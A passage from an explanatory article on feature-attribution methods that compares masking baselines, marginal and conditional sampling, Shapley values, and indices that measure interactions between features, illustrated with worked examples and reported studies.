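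Another experiment used handwritten digits altered so that the brightness of the top-left corner gave away the answer, from black for 0 to white for 9. The network relied heavily on that corner, but a black baseline would give it a score of zero on every image of a 0, because the corner is already black. Text mostly avoids this problem because an ordinary review contains no padding or mask tokens.

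### What each replacement leaves or adds

None of the common replacements is simply empty. Some leave traces of the original, and most add something new:

| Replacement | What it leaves of the original | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing in the masked place | A value that may have a meaning, such as black |
| Mean of the training data | Nothing in the masked place | A typical value, though for a yes/no feature it may be one that no real case has |
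| Most distant valid image | A great deal, rather like a photographic negative | Extreme values |
| Blur | Broad shapes and colours | Smoothness, so pixels that resemble their neighbours tend to score low |
| Uniform noise | Nothing in the masked place | Random values from the whole permitted range |
| Gaussian noise around the original value | Most of the original, if the noise is weak | Random grain |
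| Padding or mask token | The position of the word and the length of the text | A symbol that ordinary text does not contain |
| Samples from the training data | Nothing, if drawn without regard to the input | Real content from other examples |

Whether zero is a sensible baseline depends on what 0 stands for in the data. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) contrast a pixel, where 0 means black and might pass for missing information, with a feature whose values 0, 1, 2 and 3 stand for four categories. In the second case, a zero baseline sets the feature to the first category.

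Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested whether common replacements, or baselines, are neutral by giving a network images that contained nothing else. A neutral image should produce nearly equal scores for all classes, but with most baselines the network confidently predicted some class. They also measured how much information each baseline removed and how far it took images from the training data. No baseline did well on both measures, and those that removed more information generally took images further from the training data. They propose constructing a baseline image that produces zero activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off, but it ties the baseline to one network, so explanations of two networks would no longer share a baseline. Other researchers use interactions between features to learn baseline values.

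### Do some baselines work better than others?

Judging explanations by how they look is a poor way to choose what replaces a masked feature. On the altered digits, Sturmfels and colleagues found that a simple edge detector produced a picture closer to what a person would expect than integrated gradients averaged over training images did. But only integrated gradients highlighted the corner that the network was using.

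Sturmfels and colleagues therefore ran a deletion test on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. For each baseline, they ranked the pixels by importance, removed the top-ranked ones and measured how fast the score of the correct class fell. A faster fall indicates a better ranking. As baselines, training images and uniform noise beat most of the alternatives. Blur did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. In a second test, they removed a box around the centre of each explanation, and all the baselines performed about the same, only slightly better than random noise. They did not name a best baseline.

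Haug and colleagues ran a similar test on five tabular datasets, including credit-card fraud and spam, with four attribution methods, including KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. They replaced the top-ranked features with random noise. Two baselines, uniform noise and the most distant example, often did little or no better than a random control, although uniform noise had done well on images. Samples from the training data and Gaussian noise generally did well, and a constant and a blur performed similarly to each other. No baseline was best in every case.

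Haug and colleagues suggest that scores improve as the replacements come closer to the real distribution of the data. That would explain why uniform noise failed on tabular data. If most card payments are small and a few are enormous, values drawn evenly from the whole range will mostly be far larger than a typical payment. They had rescaled all continuous features to have a mean of zero, so if their constant was zero, it was also the mean. Its success is therefore weak evidence that zero would work on raw data.

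These tests share a flaw because removing the top-ranked features also requires a baseline. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on how it removed pixels. They proved that this happens even with linear models. If the test sets features to zero, methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, such as integrated gradients and occlusion, score best. If it adds uniform noise, methods that report only the gradient score best.

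In the rent model, for example, setting area to zero removes €600 and setting the floor to zero removes €200, so a test that sets features to zero favours explanations that rank area first. But adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each feature changes the rent by €5 on average for area and €20 for floor, so a test that uses this change favours explanations that rank floor first. A researcher who picks a baseline because it wins a deletion test may only have found the baseline that best matches the test.

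The reverse test, insertion, starts from an image that contains only the baseline and restores the top-ranked pixels first. Its rankings were more stable across 11 baselines, but Picard and colleagues don't take this as a sign of reliability, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. Methods therefore scored well mostly by quickly restoring enough of the picture for the network to recognise it.

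Baselines may also explain the disagreement problem, in which attribution methods disagree about which features matter. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) generated data in which the outcome was a sum of 12 separate feature effects plus noise, so that they knew each feature's true contribution. They trained networks on the data and measured how strongly each feature's scores correlated with its true contribution across cases.

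When Koenen and Wright left the data unscaled, methods with a zero baseline became less accurate as the effects grew more complicated. Using each feature's mean as the baseline corrected this. When they rescaled the data so that the mean was zero, most methods agreed, except those that report only gradients and one that weights positive and negative contributions differently. They conclude that the disagreement between methods is "mainly caused by different baselines".

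The correlation between a feature's scores and its true contributions is a measure well suited to this question. In a model that adds up its features' effects, a new baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount, which leaves the correlation unchanged. A new baseline can still reorder the features within a single case, as the two flats did. But the simulated data had no interactions or correlated features. When a model multiplies two features, as in the x₁x₂ example, a new baseline for one rescales the scores of the other, so the conclusion may not carry over to networks for images or text.

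### Averaging over many baselines

To avoid relying on a single baseline, we can compute the scores for many baselines, such as photographs from the training set, and average them. A black pixel is then compared with the same pixel in hundreds of other photographs, most of which are not black there, so it no longer scores zero automatically. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are the same whether we average the scores or first average the network's outputs for each mask.

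Averaging scores over many baselines gives a different result from using the feature's average value as the baseline, except in special cases. Koenen and Wright's study includes an outcome that depends on the square of a feature spread evenly between −1 and 2, so the feature's mean is 0.5. If an input also has the value 0.5, a mean baseline gives the feature a score of zero. Averaging over baselines gives a score of −0.75, because the square of 0.5 is 0.25 and the average of the squares over the whole range is 1.

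Some methods use the mean anyway because it takes less computation. One is h-Shap, described in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022), which divides an image into quarters, computes their Shapley values and subdivides only the quarters that matter. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that replacing hidden pixels with their mean is valid when the model is linear and the features are independent. They argue that the features in the problems they study are approximately independent, and that the model doesn't need to be linear because an image in these tasks counts as positive if any part of it does. For example, one infected cell makes a whole blood sample infected.

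There is some evidence that averaging over many baselines helps. Koenen and Wright ran another simulation in which only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and checked how many of those 10 each method ranked at the top. Methods that averaged over many baselines did clearly better than those that used a single mean baseline, although the two groups had been almost equally accurate in the earlier test.

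However, averaging needs more runs of the network. Sturmfels and colleagues found that with the same number of samples, the sum of the averaged scores was further from the change in output they were supposed to explain. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that averaging over training images often overrates irrelevant background.

Averaging still requires choosing which flats to compare with, and averaging over flats in the same building will give different scores from averaging over flats in the whole city. In the rent model, averaging also gives the same scores as the mean baseline, so a flat of average size still gets a score of zero for area.

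### Marginal and conditional sampling

Suppose a rent model also uses the number of rooms, and we hide the area of a five-room flat. Marginal sampling ignores the visible features and draws replacement areas from all flats. Conditional sampling draws only areas that fit the visible features, in this case from flats with five rooms.

Write x_S for the visible features and X for a random example from the data, and let E stand for the average. The output for a masked input is then

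marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest), given that X_S = x_S ]

Marginal and conditional sampling agree when the features are independent. When they are correlated, marginal sampling can create impossible inputs, such as a five-room flat of 20 m². Conditional sampling avoids this, but it can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses.

For text, Jumelet and Zuidema consider three kinds of marginal sampling. The first draws each missing word according to how common it is overall, the second draws it according to how common it is at that position in a sentence, and the third draws all the missing words together from the training texts. The third preserves the relations among the missing words, but like the other two, it does not depend on the visible words.

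Janzing and colleagues give a small example that shows what is at stake. Two features are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the outputs are:

| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

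The only difference is in the third row. Under conditional sampling, if the second feature is 1, the first must be 1 too, so the output is 1. The marginal Shapley values are 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second, which the model ignores. The conditional values are 0.25 for each, so the second feature gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

Janzing and colleagues regard this as a plain error. They distinguish a property of a real object from the number entered into the program. Flats with more rooms tend to be larger, but typing a different number of rooms into the program doesn't change the area entered beside it. They conclude that to find out what an input does, we should set it to a value and let the others vary as they normally would. In causal theory this is called an intervention, and the resulting average is the marginal one. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper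 had defined Shapley explanations with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones by assuming that features were independent. Janzing and colleagues say that the approximation was the right quantity, and that attempts to "improve" it were mistaken.

Their experiments add little to the argument. They computed both kinds of Shapley value for linear models and found that the marginal ones were much closer to the true contributions. But they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly its marginal Shapley value in a linear model.

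Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the main case for conditional sampling in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They object that marginal sampling produces out-of-distribution inputs. They also show that two models with the same outputs on all realistic inputs can get different marginal explanations, because these explanations depend on the models' outputs on unrealistic inputs.

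Marginal scores could help someone hide discrimination, as Sridhar and colleagues also warn. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of people, but the marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar. A network can stop using the entry for sex and still infer sex from other entries. The marginal score then correctly reflects which entries the network uses, but it would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether the network treats men and women differently.

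Frye and colleagues also tested both approaches on artificial data. Each case had 20 features that were noisy copies of one hidden bit, except that in the 1% of cases that were outliers, the first five features copied the opposite bit. A model learned to identify the outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if those five features had the five highest scores. Marginal explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional explanations were wrong far less often. Marginal explanations did worse because they mix features from cases with different hidden bits, which creates new outliers.

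This is good evidence that impossible inputs can distort an explanation, but the conditions favoured conditional sampling because Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data, which nobody does in practice. With many features, or features that take many values, few or no real examples match the visible part of the input. Conditional sampling then requires training a generative model to supply the replacements, or another network to estimate v(S) directly. Errors in that model affect the explanation, as they do with generative fill-in.

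Conditional scores can also describe the data more than the model. Frye and colleagues prove that for a perfect model, the conditional output for a set of features is the probability of the label given those features. They checked this on a survey of drug use by training 1,024 models, one for every subset of 10 features, and measuring how much each feature improved accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single model trained on all 10.

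### Choosing by purpose

Hugh Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both approaches are legitimate for different purposes. Marginal scores are true to the model, and conditional scores are true to the data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using records of 25,535 people. Conditional sampling also gave importance to body mass index, which the model didn't use but which correlates with features it did use. That is a mistake if the question is what the model uses, but it helps when checking whether a model depends indirectly on something its designers left out, such as race.

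One of their two test cases was a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their scores and replaced up to 10 of them with the average, one at a time. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal score is exactly the effect of setting a feature to its average. Still, the example illustrates the practical point that changing a feature the model ignores won't help an applicant get a loan.

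Their other case was a biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then trained a type of model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes because they spread credit across the group, including to genes the model had ignored.

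Hugh Chen and colleagues also found a simpler solution. They trained another type of linear model, which spreads weight across correlated genes by itself, and explained it with marginal scores. This worked about as well and took seconds, whereas the preparatory calculations for the conditional scores had taken six hours.

Despite their proposal, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy. Part of the reason may be that Hugh Chen and colleagues, like Janzing and colleagues, used only linear models in their experiments. A linear model applies the same weights to a five-room flat of 20 m² as to any other flat, so impossible inputs do no harm. A neural network may respond to them erratically, in which case a marginal score, which is meant to be true to the model, mostly reflects its behaviour on inputs nobody will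 give it. Hugh Chen and colleagues suggest rebuilding models around independent underlying factors, for which the two kinds of sampling give the same scores, but they leave this to future work.

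## Why do scores for single inputs miss joint effects?

The table for "not bad" has four outputs. An explanation that gives one score per word has only three numbers, the output for the empty review and the two scores added to it. Three numbers can't in general reproduce four outputs, whatever baseline the researcher picks and however the method computes the scores, because they leave out the interaction between the two words.

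### The pairwise interaction

For two features, the interaction is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

where "first only" means that the first feature keeps its value and a baseline replaces the second. The difference f(both) − f(first only) is the effect of adding the second feature when the first is already there. The difference f(second only) − f(neither) is the effect of adding the second feature when the first is missing. The formula subtracts one from the other, so it measures how much the first feature changes the effect of the second. Swapping the two features gives the same number.

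Adding "bad" after "not" raises the output by 0.40, while adding "bad" to the empty review lowers it by 0.40. The interaction is therefore 0.40 − (−0.40) = 0.80. Both single-word outputs include the output for the empty review, so subtracting them removes it once too often, and the last term of the formula adds it back.

### Four ways to combine two features

Here are four simple functions of two features. Each treats its two features alike, so one score describes both.

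| Function | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

For two inputs that are each 0 or 1, AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and XOR outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

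The leave-one-out scores differ in every row, but the zero for OR is misleading because leave-one-out misses redundant causes. Hiding either feature alone changes nothing because the other is enough, so both appear irrelevant, although hiding both changes the output from 1 to 0.

Shapley values avoid that mistake, but both are ½ for each of the first three functions, so they don't show whether hiding one feature would halve the output, reduce it to zero or leave it unchanged. For XOR both values are zero, as they would be for a network that ignored both features.

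Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, write that SHAP ignores interactions. More exactly, Shapley values include interactions but divide them up. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the part of the output that a set of features creates only when all its members are present goes to those members in equal shares. With two features, this means

Shapley value = effect of adding the feature alone + ½ × interaction

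For AND that is 0 + ½, and for OR it is 1 − ½. Leave-one-out adds the whole interaction instead of half to each feature's score, so the scores for "not bad" counted the interaction twice and their sum was 0.80 too high.

With two features, we could recover the interaction by reporting two scores for each feature, one for how much the output changes when we add it alone and one for how much it changes when we remove it from the full input. This fails with three features. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least two of the three are present, and 0 otherwise. Adding any one feature alone or removing any one from the full input leaves the output unchanged, so both scores are zero for every feature. The Shapley values are ⅓ each, the same as if each feature independently added ⅓ to the output.

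### What equal shares hide

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) use an example to show that Shapley values can reveal little about individual features. The model in the example multiplies its features together, and the features are independent and average zero. The expected output is then zero unless every feature is known, so each of the d features gets an equal share of the output, exactly f(x)/d, even if one feature is 10 and another is 0.1.

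Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the requirement that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their scores, which is one of the conditions that make Shapley values unique. Without it, a rule that gives zero to features that do nothing and divides the total equally among the others would also be acceptable. That rule is useless for a linear model, because a feature with a huge effect scores the same as one with a tiny effect. Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for a model that multiplies its features, at least to someone who wants to know which change to the input would alter the output most.

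*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example that combines a single-input term with a product: X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, again with independent features that average zero. For the input (1, 1, 1), all three Shapley values are 1. These values make sense as shares of the prediction, because the product contributes 2, which X₂ and X₃ split equally. But a small change to X₂ or X₃ moves the output twice as far as the same change to X₁. The paper proposes giving X₂ and X₃ a joint score instead.

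Redundant causes raise a different difficulty. Kumar and colleagues use the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of beetles that grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. Lipton held that the temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because only the temperature is necessary. Kumar and colleagues say that dividing credit among all three causes conflicts with this view.

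Shapley values handle some beetles better than this criticism suggests. If a beetle has both mutations, temperature scores ⅔ and each mutation ⅙. If it has only one, temperature and that mutation score ½ each, so the scores no longer favour temperature. Leave-one-out does well on the beetle with both mutations, giving 1 to temperature and 0 to each mutation. Those zeros are misleading about what contributed to the long wings, but they correctly show that neither mutation was individually necessary.

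### Negation

Suppose that the network from the two-word table also gives 0.90 for "good" and 0.20 for "not good", with 0.40 for "not" and 0.50 for the empty review as before. The word "not" then gets these scores in the two reviews:

| Review | Effect of adding "not" alone | Leave-one-out score of "not" | Shapley value of "not" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | −0.10 | +0.70 | +0.30 | +0.80 |
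| not good | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.60 |

By itself, "not" has almost no effect, and that effect is the same in both reviews. The rest of its score comes from its interaction with the neighbouring word. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives a real example in which LIME explains a sentiment classifier's predictions for two sentences. A reader who learns from the first that "not" is positive will misjudge the second, where it isn't positive. The interaction is also specific to one review, and its sign differs between the two reviews, but it shows that the effect of "not" depends on the word it modifies.

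*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) uses this to test the network. Negation should appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and if it doesn't, the network needs fixing. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) looked for such interactions in an LSTM, a type of network that reads text word by word. It took short phrases with a negation from a collection of film reviews, scored each phrase, and subtracted the scores of the negation and of the words it negated. The differences clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting", and both kinds were near the extremes of the range of interactions. These scores are evidence that a network can learn negation as an interaction, but they came from a method that follows the network's internal calculations, so they don't show that masking will find it.

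Interactions between pairs of words may not capture every joint effect. In "not very bad", an example from *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), "not" interacts with "very bad" as a unit. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that interactions are especially important in language because they let a network build larger units out of smaller ones.

Language is also often redundant. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) found that when a review contains several negative words, each gets a less negative score than it would alone, so the words have positive interactions. For example, suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the output from 0.50 to 0.10 alone, and together lower it to 0.05. Each word's leave-one-out score is then only −0.05, as in the OR row, and their interaction is 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.50 = +0.35. This positive interaction means that the two words together lower the output by less than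 the sum of their separate effects, not that they make the review more positive.

Part of this redundancy may come from measuring the output as a probability. A probability can't fall below zero, so two strongly negative words can't both have their full effect. If each word lowered the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the other was present, the output with both would be about 0.01. The interaction would then be about 0.31 in probability but zero in log-odds. Anyone reporting an interaction therefore has to state which output it refers to.

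### What a straight line leaves out

LIME's linear model has a coefficient for each word but no term for two words together. If the four rows of a two-word table have equal weight, the best fit misses every output by a quarter of the interaction, which is 0.20 for "not bad" and 0.15 for "not good". The fitting procedure treats these errors as it would treat random noise. The fit gives both features a coefficient of ½ for the additive, AND and OR functions, the same as their Shapley values.

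Drawing more masks makes LIME's scores more stable, but they still don't show how words interact. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, prove that as the number of masks grows, LIME's coefficients settle on fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and the method's settings. Mardaoui and Garreau still view LIME fairly favourably. For simple decision trees, it gives large coefficients to the words that decide the prediction, so it can find the right words even when it can't show how they combine.

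They also found that the coefficient of one word, "came", changed sign with the bandwidth, the setting that controls how much LIME favours lightly masked copies. The coefficient was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. If the words' effects were purely additive, then with enough masks every bandwidth would give nearly the same coefficients, so the change of sign suggests that the words interact.

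Some of that interaction can arise before the text reaches the classifier. The version of LIME that Mardaoui and Garreau studied converts each text into a vector of word frequencies, gives rare words more weight, and rescales the vector to a fixed length. Deleting one word therefore raises the values of all the remaining words. Even a classifier that only adds up weighted frequencies will show interactions under this kind of masking.

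### Sets of features

An optimised mask avoids dividing credit but doesn't show how the features it selects work together. Suppose an inclusion mask must give an output above 0.9. The search will keep both features for the additive function and both for AND, although one feature alone gives half the output for the additive function and zero for AND. The mask doesn't record those outputs, so we can find the difference only by running the network on parts of the selected set.

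Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, also returns a set, but it tests the set on many inputs. It looks for a rule such as "the text contains 'not' and 'bad'", keeps those words fixed, and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech. The rule counts as an anchor if, with high probability, the classifier gives the original prediction for at least 95% of the resulting texts. If several rules qualify, the search favors the one that applies to the most texts. The anchor {not, bad} is much clearer than two scores because it shows that the two words together are enough for the prediction. It doesn't show what the classifier does when one of them is missing.

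### Testing additive explanations on models with known parts

Methods that give additive scores can disagree badly. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) reports a prediction for which LIME gave three features scores of −0.16, 0.41 and −0.03, while SHAP gave them 0.41, −0.09 and 0.24. All three signs are reversed, though the disagreement can't show which method is wrong. The paper suggests interactions as the cause, since the methods would give similar results for an additive model.

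In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built models whose correct explanations they knew. Each model was a sum of parts that each used one feature or combined a few, so a part's contribution to a prediction was the number it added to the sum.

They generated 2,000 such formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features and with interactions of up to three features, and discarded 16 that produced invalid numbers. They then tested five explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and SHAPR, a version of SHAP that uses conditional sampling. Before comparing the results, they corrected for differences in what the methods report. LIME, for instance, gives slopes for data like these, whereas SHAP gives contributions. (A negative slope and a negative feature value make a positive contribution, which may account for some of the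 reversed signs in the earlier example.)

Every method became less accurate as the number of features and the number and size of interactions grew. SHAP did best. LIME could explain only 39% of the formulas, compared with 91% for SHAP, and it seemed to improve with more features only because it failed on the harder formulas. SHAPR did much worse than SHAP. The features in these formulas were independent, so both methods were estimating the same values and SHAPR must have estimated them less accurately. Its poor result is therefore not evidence against conditional sampling itself.

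Carmichael and Scheirer also trained models with known parts on real data. These are the results for the neural networks, where an error of 0 means that the scores were in the correct proportions and 1 means that they bore no relation to the correct ones:

| Data | LIME error | SHAP error | Overlap between single features and the network's parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.979 |
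| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.971 |
| FICO (loan repayment) | 0.193 | 0.001 | 0.659 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.500 |

SHAP's errors are very low, but the last column shows that the first two networks had hardly any interactions to explain. The overlap is 1 if every part uses one feature and ½ if every part combines two, as in the digit network.

The comparison also used a lenient test for interactions. Single-feature scores can't be matched directly to a part of the model that uses two features, so Carmichael and Scheirer added up the scores of the features involved and compared the totals. Exact Shapley values computed with marginal sampling always pass this test, because the scores of features that interact only with one another add up to exactly their joint contribution. AND, OR and the additive function would all pass with scores of ½ and ½. SHAP's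 remaining errors therefore came from estimating the scores, and the study doesn't measure how much a reader loses when Shapley values divide an interaction between features.

LIME did worse, often getting even the totals wrong. However, this study fitted LIME's line to feature values sampled around the input, not to masks that switch words or image patches on and off, so the results may not apply to text and images. Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with "a nuanced 'no'". They add that methods that struggle on models made of separate parts are unlikely to do better on ordinary networks, which have more and larger interactions.

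### When is a summary enough?

A defender of additive scores could reply that they are meant to summarize the table rather than reproduce it, and that a summary is useful because it leaves things out. As Xu and colleagues point out, listing a separate effect for every set of features produces an explanation that grows exponentially with the number of features and is hard to read.

Scores for single inputs are enough for some purposes. Shapley values are designed to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features, and any fair division has to split joint effects somehow. Scores can also reveal that a model relies on a feature that shouldn't matter. LIME's list included the word "Posting", which was enough to show that the newsgroup classifier was unreliable, without knowing which words "Posting" interacted with. But a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores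 a feature, because a feature in an XOR can also score zero.

A summary can be better than a more exact explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that gave a person a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change would have reversed the prediction, so the anchor needed nine of the person's 12 attributes and showed little except that the case was borderline. They suggest LIME's scores may be preferable in such cases.

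Scores are a poor guide to how changing the input will affect the output. When both features are present, removing one takes the output of AND to zero but leaves the output of OR unchanged, yet the Shapley values are the same. Scores can mislead even when the model has only one feature. Kumar and colleagues consider the model 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a Shapley value of +2. The positive value might encourage the person to raise x further, but the output is already at its maximum. A leave-one-out score is more useful if the planned change is to set the feature to its baseline.

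Scores can also be a poor guide to what a model will do with new inputs. In the *Anchors* study, 26 students with some training in machine learning saw explanations and then predicted the model's outputs for new cases, but could also answer "I don't know". After seeing one explanation of an income model, they were right in 68% of the cases they answered when the explanation came from LIME, and in 100% when it was an anchor. On one of two image-question tasks, they were right 57.5% of the time with LIME, slightly less than with no explanation (61.5%), and 93% of the time with anchors.

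After two explanations of the income model, however, LIME was slightly ahead of anchors, at 90% to 87%. Students with anchors also answered fewer questions, 43% compared with 89% for students with LIME after the first income explanation. An anchor states when it applies as well as which features work together, so knowing when to say "I don't know" may have helped students as much as knowing which features combine.

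The defence also depends on readers knowing that the scores are a summary. Kumar and colleagues cite interviews and a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent, yet used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

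## How are interactions measured, and what do they cost?

The pairwise formula compares four outputs, which cover every possible masking of a two-word review. In a thirty-word review, measuring the interaction between "not" and "bad" also requires deciding whether to keep all, some or none of the other 28 words, and each choice can give a different result.

### The Shapley interaction index

One solution is to average over all the possibilities. Let T be the set of other features that stay visible, and let Δᵢⱼ(T) be the interaction of features i and j in that setting:

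Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of these interactions:

I(i, j) = Σ over all T containing neither i nor j of [ |T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ(T)

The weights come from random orderings, as they do for the Shapley value. If we treat i and j as one unit and order the resulting d − 1 units at random, the factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the features in T come before the pair. With only two features, T is always empty and the index is the pairwise formula.

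Suppose a network needs three particular sentences to answer a question, so it outputs 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. In the index for the first two sentences, T is either empty or contains the third, and each case has a weight of ½. Without the third sentence, all four outputs are 0, so the interaction is 0. With it, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The index is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

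An average can also hide an interaction. The earlier function outputs 1 when at least two of three features are present. Any two of its features have an interaction of +1 when the third is missing, because both are needed, and −1 when the third is present, because either is enough. These values average to zero, so the index is the same as for features that never interact.

### What should the scores add up to?

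The Shapley interaction index belongs to a family of indices that average the same differences with different weights (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, 2026). The best-known indices also differ in what their scores should add up to.

Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi, have the strictest requirement. Every set of features gets a score, and for any set S, the scores of S and all its subsets must add up to v(S). This determines every score, including the empty set's, which is the baseline output. In "not bad", the scores are 0.50 for the empty review, −0.10 for "not", −0.40 for "bad" and 0.80 for the pair. We can rebuild the whole table from these scores, but there are as many scores as rows.

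The Shapley-Taylor index scores only sets of at most k features. The scores must add up to the difference between the full and baseline outputs, but they need not reproduce the outputs for other masked inputs. Sets smaller than k keep their Harsanyi dividends. Sets of exactly k features keep theirs too, and each larger set's dividend is split equally among the k-feature sets it contains. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) compares the scores of the k-feature sets to the remainder term of a Taylor series, which includes everything the earlier terms leave out.

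*Faith-Shap* (2022) has the same limit and total, but chooses the scores that best predict the whole table. It weights the fit as KernelSHAP does, so with a limit of one feature it gives ordinary Shapley values.

For the network that needs three sentences, with the last two methods limited to pairs, the scores are:

| Index | Each sentence | Each pair | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividends | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
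| Shapley interaction index | ⅓ | ½ | 1 | 3½ |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | not scored | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | not scored | 1 |

Each row is correct by its own definition. The Shapley interaction index doesn't require its scores to add up to a set total, and they count the same joint effect several times. Faith-Shap gives each sentence a negative score even though adding a sentence never lowers the output, but its predictions for incomplete sets are closer overall. Its predictions are off by ⅙ when one or two sentences are present, while Shapley-Taylor's are exact for one sentence but off by ⅓ for two.

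The indices can disagree even more sharply. When any two of three features are enough to produce the output, Shapley-Taylor gives ⅓ to each pair and nothing to single features, while Faith-Shap gives ⅓ to each single feature and nothing to pairs. Two features therefore have no unique interaction score, and a score means little unless it is reported with the index, its size limit, the baseline and the output.

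### Integrated Hessians: following a path

Integrated Hessians, introduced in *Explaining Explanations*, uses derivatives instead of masks. It applies integrated gradients twice and so relies on second derivatives, which measure how fast the effect of one feature changes as another feature changes.

For the product x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, the method assigns half of the product to the pair and a quarter to each feature alone. The scores add up to the output, but they include a separate effect for each feature, even though neither has any effect when the other is at its baseline. Harsanyi dividends would assign the whole product to the pair.

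The method needs access to the network's derivatives and relies on the second derivatives to reveal interactions. *How does this interaction affect me?* points out that this rules out networks with ReLU units. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even where features interact strongly. Replacing the ReLU units with a smooth approximation avoids this problem, but the explanation then describes a slightly different network.

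### Archipelago: finding groups first

*How does this interaction affect me?* proposes another method, Archipelago, which needs only the network's outputs. It works in two stages:

1. For each pair of features, compute the interaction twice, once with all other features present and once with all of them masked. Square both results and average them.
2. Select the strongest pairs, merge any that overlap into groups, and score each group by the change in output when it is added to the baseline input.

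Archipelago squares interactions before averaging them, so opposite interactions don't cancel. When the output needs any two of three features, it averages (+1)² and (−1)² to get 1, while the Shapley interaction index is 0. For 50 features, Archipelago's first stage takes only 2,552 runs of the network because many pairs can share the same outputs.

This saving relies on the assumption that no interaction of more than three features requires some to be present and others masked. That seems reasonable if a masked word is neutral, but less so if the network responds to the mask itself.

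Archipelago's second stage scores a group by its total effect on the output, not by its interaction. In the earlier example, "bad" and "awful" together lowered the output from 0.50 to 0.05, so the group's score is −0.45. Their interaction was +0.35, because each word made the other partly redundant. The paper argues that people find a negative score for two negative words easier to understand, which is probably true, but the score doesn't show how the words combine.

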